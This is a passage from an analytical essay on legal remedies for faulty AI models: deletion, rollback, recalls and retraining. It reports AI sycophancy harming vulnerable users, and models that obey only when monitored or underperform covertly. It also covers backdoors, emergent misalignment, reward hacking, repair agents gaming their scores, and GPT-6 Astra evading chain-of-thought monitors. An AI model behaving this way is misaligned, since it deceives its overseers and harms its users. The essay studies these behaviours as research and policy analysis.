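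Only the use-based form fits a model with an unwanted goal, because a model can acquire such a goal from lawful data. It also suits a developer that cannot repair its model. But the company keeps its data, training methods and staff, so a new model trained the same way may well have the same goal.

Lee's objections mostly concern whom deletion would harm. Many firms may contribute to one AI product, and many products may depend on one underlying model. Suppose a lender builds an unfair credit-scoring tool on a general-purpose model, and a court orders the model deleted. Schools and translators that used the same model for unrelated work would lose it, while the lender could move to a competitor's model within weeks. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but she thinks these conditions will often not be met. Ordinary recalls range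 from warning labels and minor repairs to refunds and a halt in sales, and she would like similarly varied remedies for AI.

In *The Deletion Remedy*, the other article under review, Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC's practice is disproportionate. He describes it as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data can lead to the deletion of a whole model. He argues that any one person's data contribute too little to a large language model to justify that. He wants courts to ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, they could still order deletion after weighing the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and alternatives such as fine-tuning, unlearning and filtering.

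Kaminski doubts that courts could easily put a value on the data, and deletion was attractive partly because it did not require them to. Unlearning is an alternative, but if it mostly hides information, a court that prefers it to deletion may be choosing a gentler remedy that leaves the information in the model.

Deleting the model behind ChatGPT to correct a birth date would be clearly disproportionate, and noyb did not ask for it. The threat of deletion makes more sense where the harm is grave and continuing. Even then, a court would want to know whether withdrawing the model from use, as the recall powers in European AI law provide, would protect people just as well.

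### Whether the right to correction is a ban

Critics can argue that the European rules, applied strictly, ban large language models, because every model sometimes produces false statements about people and no developer can reliably correct them in the weights. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, accepts part of this argument. She says a system that cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", and that the technology must follow the law, "not the other way around".

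Her conclusion is narrower than a ban on chatbots, since a model that declined to discuss private citizens could still write code and summarise reports. It assumes that a filter can reliably tell when an answer is about a private citizen, which is not easy. There is also a good reason not to accept "we can't" as a complete defence. OpenAI could not correct the model after the complaints arrived, but it had chosen to release it. If a company escapes a duty by selling a product it cannot correct, its competitors have less reason to build one they can correct.

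However, Article 5 requires every reasonable step, and what is reasonable depends partly on what engineers know how to do. The Garante took this view in 2023, allowing erasure where correction was impossible. Its approach is more defensible than either extreme because it kept the duty but gave the company another way to meet it. Whether blocking counts as erasure is unsettled. If it does, OpenAI can comply whenever someone complains, though ChatGPT would become somewhat less useful. If the law requires the information to be removed from the weights, the 88% result suggests that no developer using those methods could honestly claim to comply, and the critics would be largely right.

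Enforcement so far has fallen short of a ban. Italy kept ChatGPT out for about a month and let it back with the correction problem unsolved. The only large fine no longer stands, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Before imposing another, a regulator would also have to assess whether the company was negligent, as European case law requires. A court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million penalty against Amazon in March 2026 because the regulator had not done this, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

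To fine OpenAI over a false murder story, a regulator would therefore have to identify a precaution that the company had failed to take. OpenAI's inability to edit a single fact would be a weak basis for a fine, since nobody else could do it either. A stronger basis would be that OpenAI let ChatGPT answer questions about private people without a check for accusations of crime.

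## GPT-4o's flattery: repair by going back to the previous version

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, flatter its users far more than before. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the previous version. It could reverse this change even though it could not correct one birth date in ChatGPT. Its engineers did not have to find the source of the flattery in the weights, because they replaced the entire model.

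### Five days in April

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the April 2025 update on Thursday the 24th and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began moving all users back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

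Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### What OpenAI blamed, and what its tests had shown

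In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers.

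During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each score determines which answers the training favours. In an invented example, an honest answer to someone's bad business plan scores 8 on the main measure and 4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. OpenAI believes that its changes together similarly weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It presented this as an early assessment, without results from retraining the model with each change left out.

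OpenAI's tests had not caught the flattery. The new version of GPT-4o did well on the standard sets of test questions, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. But the A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a more flattering model would tend to score better in both.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published guide to model behaviour discourages it. With good quantitative results, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

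Someone harmed during those few days would therefore have a stronger negligence argument than Arve Hjalmar Holmen has over the invented murder story. OpenAI could have tested for flattery or withheld the update without knowing how to repair the model.

### Why going back worked

OpenAI could go back to the previous version because the flattery came with a single update, users noticed it almost at once, and the company had kept the earlier weights. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so engineers could load the old weights and direct people's questions to them. They did not need to know which change had caused the flattery, or whether the flattery was a habit or the sign of a goal. The repair was also easier to verify, since the public had already used the earlier version and OpenAI knew roughly how it behaved. However, going back meant losing whatever the update had improved.

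A court could also easily word an order to restore the version that ran on 23 April. It would specify exactly what the company must do, unlike an order against flattery in general, and an inspector with access to the company's systems could check compliance. But by the time a court ordered a company to go back one version, the company might already be several versions ahead. The FTC's case against Amazon lasted 27 months from complaint to settlement, while GPT-4o spent only about 21 months in ChatGPT before OpenAI retired it for most users.

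### When there is no good version to go back to

Going back to an earlier version also restores its faults. OpenAI claimed only that the earlier version of GPT-4o was "more balanced". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, points to press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced before the update, and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse. Those accounts are anecdotes, and nobody had a figure for how often this happened. Still, by August 2025, months after the rollback, OpenAI had acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog).

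If the tendency to flatter comes from training on human approval, every version trained that way may have some of it. The company could then go back to its least flattering version, but that version might still have the fault. Similarly, if an unwanted goal was already present in the old version and only became visible in the new one, going back would remove the visible signs but leave the goal in place.

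The April fault was also unusually easy to see, because many people received absurd praise at the same time and enough of them complained. A person whose delusion a chatbot confirms may like the answer and click the thumbs-up button instead of complaining. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, or only when the model does not detect a test, could go unnoticed for much longer. At a rate of five major updates a year, removing a fault introduced by the first and discovered after the fifth would mean undoing all five, and would be possible only if someone could tell which version was the last without the fault.

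Customers come to depend on the newer version. If an insurer has built its claims process around a model that can read long documents, and the previous version could not, going back would be close to losing the product. OpenAI already recognises that moving to a newer model can also disrupt customers' work. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work relies on a previous model can keep using some older models for a limited period.

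### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people depended on GPT-4o for its company. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who credited the old model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he conceded the company had "underestimated" how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. On 12 August he announced its return for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

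On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that they would lose GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could mean about 100,000 people. Some users begged Altman to keep the model. Others tried to recreate it on their own computers, using GPT-4o to train the copy.

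They could do this because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept it in its API, which programmers use to run its models in their own software. Business customers also kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI attributed the retirement to falling use and better replacements, and did not describe it as a safety measure.

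In April users objected to too much flattery, and in August users, perhaps some of the same ones, objected to losing a warm companion. A company that trains on users' approval may find it hard to separate warmth from flattery. OpenAI said that the demand for GPT-4o's conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who ordered a company to withdraw a model for being too agreeable would probably face protests from the people most attached to it, who may also be among those most at risk. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a researcher named Lai's study of the protests. Lai proposes planned endings for models, such as optional access to the old version for a time. That would soften a withdrawal but also keep the faulty model in use for longer.

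### The attorneys general ask for recalls

In the United States, state attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. In a letter of 9 December 2025, state attorneys general (2025) urged 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to act against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The 42 signatories (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025) cited news reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder-suicide and hospital admissions for psychosis.

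The attorneys general based their explanation of the cause partly on OpenAI's account of the April update. They accepted that giving too much weight to users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Yet they also called such outputs dark patterns, a term for designs that manipulate people, and warned that allowing them to spread might break state laws on defective products and unfair practices. These positions are compatible if a company is responsible for what its training produces, whether or not it intended the result. That seems fair in the case of GPT-4o, since OpenAI chose the new reward and released the update despite its testers' doubts. However, holding companies responsible in this way may make others less willing to publish such frank accounts.

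In the letter, which was not a court order, the attorneys general made 16 requests and asked companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Six of the requests show how much the demands on a company varied.

| Request | What the company must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Show a permanent warning on the screen where people type | Know that harmful outputs are possible |
| Test for harmful flattery and delusion before release | Design a test that detects them |
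| Notify people who may have received such outputs | Find the harmful conversations |
| Publish the changes made to training after each detection | Know what it changed |
| Prevent unlawful outputs on children's accounts | Repair the model, or block the outputs reliably |
| Recall the product if it "cannot stem" dangerous outputs | Withdraw the product |

The attorneys general asked for "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success", their only request written for a company that has tried to fix its model and failed. A footnote cites as an example the checklist of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of goods such as toys and heaters. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers is easier to recall than a heater, because the heater's maker has to reach the owners and persuade them to stop using it.

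The difficulty is deciding when to recall a chatbot. The attorneys general did not define "cannot stem" in their letter. If stemming dangerous flattery means ending it altogether, probably all 13 companies would have had to recall their chatbots immediately. If it means keeping such outputs rare, a company needs a way to count them and a limit on how many are acceptable, and the letter provides neither. There have also been few chatbot recalls to learn from. OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 is probably the best-known success, but OpenAI had a serviceable older model to use as a replacement.

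*Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not respond. No company appears to have published a formal reply by the January deadline, although some may have answered privately.

In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, that covered sycophancy among other subjects (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). OpenAI said it would respond constructively. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, state attorneys general (2026) wrote of the company's "inability to control" its products.

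On 14 October eight states, five of which had signed the December letter, sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, and they want court orders requiring it to change how the chatbot operates, along with penalties and damages, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, described the fault as "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the safeguards. The states have not yet proved any of this. If Mayes is right that the tendency comes from ChatGPT's training in general, and not from one bad update, OpenAI could not comply with such an order by restoring the previous version.

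## Training a model out of covert behaviour

A developer with no sound earlier version of a model to restore has to train the model further to repair it. The results are hardest to judge when the behaviour is covert, meaning that the model breaks a rule and conceals it. In the extreme form, which researchers call scheming, the model behaves as its developer intends during training and tests but pursues its own goal at other times. Experiments since 2024 suggest that developers can often reduce a fault once they can measure it, but struggle to find concealed faults and to show that a repair has worked.

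### From planted backdoors to anti-scheming training

In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which they deliberately trained models to behave deceptively only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Engineers call this a backdoor. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which engineers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the experiment showed that such behaviour can survive all three methods, and that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

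The models learned to deceive from direct examples, so the experiment tested whether training could remove deception, not how a model might acquire it by accident. In the 2026 experiments, later fine-tuning sometimes erased the backdoor, sometimes left all or part of it in place, and sometimes rerouted it.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models not to scheme. They used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The model first learns from examples in which the reasoning refers to the rules, then goes through reinforcement learning, where a grader that has the rules gives higher scores to answers that comply. In principle the model can then apply a rule to situations the examples didn't cover, which matters to a developer that can't foresee every form of covert behaviour.

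The training improved behaviour in tests, but *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains as hard to separate from the model's better recognition of tests. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model takes 1,000 tests. Before the training, it recognises 300 of them as tests and behaves well in those, but takes a covert action in 98 of the other 700, so its measured rate is 9.8%. After the training, it recognises 800 and takes a covert action in 28 of the other 200, so its measured rate is 2.8%. Among the tests it doesn't recognise, the rate is 14% both times. If real work never looks like a test, customers have gained nothing from the training. The actual training may have done much better, but the measured rate alone cannot show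 that.

### What a reward cannot distinguish

Baum and colleagues argue that no training by reward can penalise misbehaviour that goes undetected. They compare a trained model to a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it. Their main example is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that negotiates by email for a client and must never disclose private messages. Training can lower the agent's score only when a reviewer or an automatic check detects a disclosure, so it penalises neither an agent that never discloses anything nor one that discloses only when nobody will notice.

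Rewards for finishing the task then favour secret disclosure. Suppose that an agent earns 10 points for closing a deal and loses 50 if a reviewer notices a disclosure. In 5 of 100 practice negotiations, it can close the deal only through a disclosure that the reviewer will miss. An agent that discloses in those 5 cases finishes 50 points ahead of one that never discloses, so the algorithm reinforces secret disclosure. Raising the penalty to 500 would change nothing, because the reviewer never applies it in those cases. Even certain detection may not be enough, since an agent that weighs the penalty against the reward will accept losing 50 points to close a deal worth 60.

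The argument concerns what training favours, and Baum and colleagues do not claim that any particular model has turned out this way. They also allow that a network might form something like a firm rule. A model could learn "never disclose" from the cases reviewers checked and apply it everywhere, which would also earn a good score.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns when it already has a goal that conflicts with a rule it is trained to follow. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the harmless-sounding goal of helping as many people as possible over time. Then they trained it in simulated jobs where a company rule conflicted with that goal. In the sales job, for example, it had to recommend the paid plan even to customers for whom the free one was enough. They rewarded the model only for the quality of its work and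 for following the rule. A monitor watched every training session, and the model could discover this from its surroundings.

Before this training, the model obeyed the rules more often under monitoring than without it, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on which of the three jobs it was doing. After the training, the gap was 43 to 95 points. When the model obeyed under monitoring, its written reasoning nearly always described obedience as a means to an end. In one example from before the training, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a non-profit against the harm to future customers if a reviewer took it out of service.

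A control model without the implanted traits showed no such pattern after the same training in two of the jobs. In the third it showed some, but because it tended to follow policy, not because it reasoned about oversight. The effect appeared fully in one other open-weight model, partly in a second and not at all in the Nemotron family. The team worded the tasks to bring out as much reasoning about oversight as possible, so the figures show that the effect can happen but are weak evidence of how often ordinary training would cause it.

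For a regulator, the contrast with the control is more useful than the size of the gap. The same training taught one model to follow a rule and another to follow it only when supervised. Because every training session was monitored, both models could earn the same reward, and the developer could not tell them apart from its training records.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count a model's written remarks about being tested. A model may not mention everything that affects its answer, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally raised the possibility that a scenario was a test but rarely expressed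 certainty. This is mildly reassuring, though the model may not have written down every suspicion.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' remarks about being tested with signals inside the models. They built a probe, a simple calculation on a network's internal activity, from pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested whether it could separate ordinary users' questions from those in a standard honesty test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer in each of six open-weight models. Another AI system read the models' answers and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

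The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts, with a correlation below 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The internal signal is not proof that a model uses the distinction, and the probe may partly pick up the style of test questions. But when the team strengthened the test-like signal, the models made more remarks about tests, so the signal has some influence on what they write. In the Olmo models, which come with copies saved at each stage of training, the signal was already present after pretraining and grew clearer with the first round of fine-tuning, so a developer could not remove it just by leaving out anti-scheming training.

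Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested and observe how its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing its awareness of tests, and that the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

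However, awareness does not always make a model look safer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. When the team framed harmful requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably indicates how safe a model will be in use, so a regulator could not simply subtract a standard amount from a test result.

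A model's suspicion that it is being tested can spoil the test even when researchers can see it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) quotes a model trying to decide between its grader's preference and that of OpenAI's leadership: "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" If such a model then sides with the leadership, researchers can't tell whether it preferred to or was avoiding the trap. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model too often remarked that it was being tested. A court that made a release depend on an independent assessment could therefore fail to get one.

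### How few examples restored good behaviour

Some faults have proved easy to reverse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

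Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that the bad examples strengthen the disreputable ones. They found a signal inside GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature, that distinguished the misaligned copies from the others. Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned copies. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open-weight models, and returned misaligned models almost to normal by adjusting one feature at a time.

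Ordinary retraining also worked. The OpenAI team took a copy that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to a set of 44 test questions counted as misaligned, and that was one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% about as fast. But the copy retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so some effect of the original training seems to have remained. The team warned that the result applies to this specific type of fault.

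*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to restore the model, and it even resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the restored model again. This does not refute OpenAI's result, which concerned another model and other data, but it shows that a superficial difference between datasets can make a model seem repaired.

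Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether misaligned behaviour survives retraining. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When an instruction told it to format its answers like a piece of code, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

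Mixing the good and bad examples in a single round of training concealed far more misalignment. In one case, a fifth of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code, and under 0.4% of the time otherwise. This matters for commercial models, because bad examples that slip into a developer's data will normally be a small part of it. The fault remained in the weights after standard questions stopped revealing it, as facts do after machine unlearning hides them.

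Training a model directly against the unwanted signal can fail as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise the misaligned persona during training. In both, the model developed the trait in another way. The paper's own method blocks the relevant part of the model's internal activity outright, and it remained effective through a second pass over the training data.

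### Preventing a fault by changing the training prompt

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the automatic checks without solving the problem. Models that learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that later training on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, left one model still misaligned in certain contexts.

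Anthropic had more success with a change made before the fault developed. During training, it told the model that exploiting the checks was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat on those tasks, but it developed much less of the wider misalignment. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission breaks no rules, so it does not learn to act as an assistant that breaks them.

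*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this independently. Models that learned to exploit their scoring became more misaligned, while models that never learned to do so did not. With inoculation prompts, the cheating models scored about the same as those that had never cheated. The study also tested whether training a model on invented documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour would give the same benefit. The model adopted that belief and kept to it in debate, but it became misaligned anyway. A model's statements about its values were therefore a poor guide to how training had changed its conduct.

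Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also hide a fault. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could also bring out the claim. Training on a model's own answers and including its reasoning are both closer to Anthropic's practice, and each change generally reduced hidden misalignment without eliminating it.

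Inoculation can prevent a fault but not repair it, so a developer has to expect the fault before training begins. Developers can now expect reward hacking, so a court deciding whether a company had been negligent could reasonably ask why it had not used a cheap precaution that others had published and tested.

### Ten measurable faults and an automated search for repairs

The strongest evidence that repair works comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten widely studied faults that a model in use might plausibly have.

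| Fault | What counted as the fault |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Saying, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false |
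| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know |

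Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

The score came from three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the team calculated what fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed. If training raised the model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score was 1, the method had closed half the gap: (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The team combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another gives 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, and no improvement on even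 one test gives zero. The team also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on ten tests the agents never saw, one for each fault. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Optimising against just one test did not produce a result that carried over, so a regulator who named a single test in an order would probably get a model that did well only on that test.

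The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the best automated method outperformed those ideas on all seven faults they covered. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The full system also left some gaps wide, closing only 23% and 29% of the one on sycophancy in two comparison runs.

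In the experiment closest to commercial practice, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents had to reduce all ten faults at once, and the team rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The best version was trained on only about 2,400 examples.

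Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (about 2.4%) for cheating. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. A company that used such agents to repair a model would therefore have to check the agents as well as the model.

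*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from the same fellowship programme, also supports this. It describes an earlier agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Neither study is independent of Anthropic, and both dealt with faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to work on if a fault were new or too rare to have a test. They also did not check whether the improvement lasts through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's o3 became more focused on its grader.

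### What a court could ask for

Developers often detect unwanted behaviour too late. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Internal signals may eventually give earlier warning. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for. A disclosure mandate can therefore require a company to report the faults it has found, and perhaps how it searched, but it cannot reveal faults the company has not found.

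Repair is the most promising of the three abilities, if the order fits what training can do. No company could meet an order to eliminate deception, but an order to reduce it by a stated amount on several tests, including some the company has not seen, would resemble the task that the automated agents completed. The order could also cover the training itself. Baum and colleagues recommend easing the pressure to finish tasks by any means, for instance by rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. They expect this to make violations rarer but not to end them.

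Verification is the weakest part. Baum and colleagues maintain that no behavioural test can settle whether a model complies when nobody is watching, because the test itself involves watching the model. That seems too strong for violations that leave a trace. A company can keep records of real work and have reviewers read a random sample later, and the model can't know at the time which jobs they will pick. FTC staff who pose as Prime customers rely on much the same principle. But reviewers will miss some violations even with the full record, and customers' privacy limits how much they may read.

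Where the harm is serious, Baum and colleagues would rather make a violation impossible than train the model to avoid it. The negotiating agent, for example, would have no access to the private messages, or no means of sending their contents to the other side. A court can describe these ordinary software controls and an inspector can check them, as with Amazon's pages. They work only for violations that someone can specify in advance, and they make the agent less useful. For anything else, a developer that cannot show its training has worked can still withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

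## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released with known faults, one withheld

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published an account of its strengths and faults. On 28 September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model overstepped its instructions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. No court or regulator ordered either decision, but publishing a model's faults is roughly what a disclosure mandate requires, and a developer that cannot repair its model in time can only withhold it.

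### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This ability increases the damage Astra can do if it exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI has a greater need to be able to monitor it.

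Automated monitors scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs of trouble. OpenAI reported that these monitors work less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

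OpenAI stressed that it had seen this evasion largely when it instructed the model to evade. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes the results as proof that Astra schemes of its own accord, but it does little to show that tests would catch a model that did. The newsletter Transformer quotes the longer technical document that OpenAI published with the model, which says that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. This was a concern rather than a measured result, but OpenAI's own tests could not rule it out.

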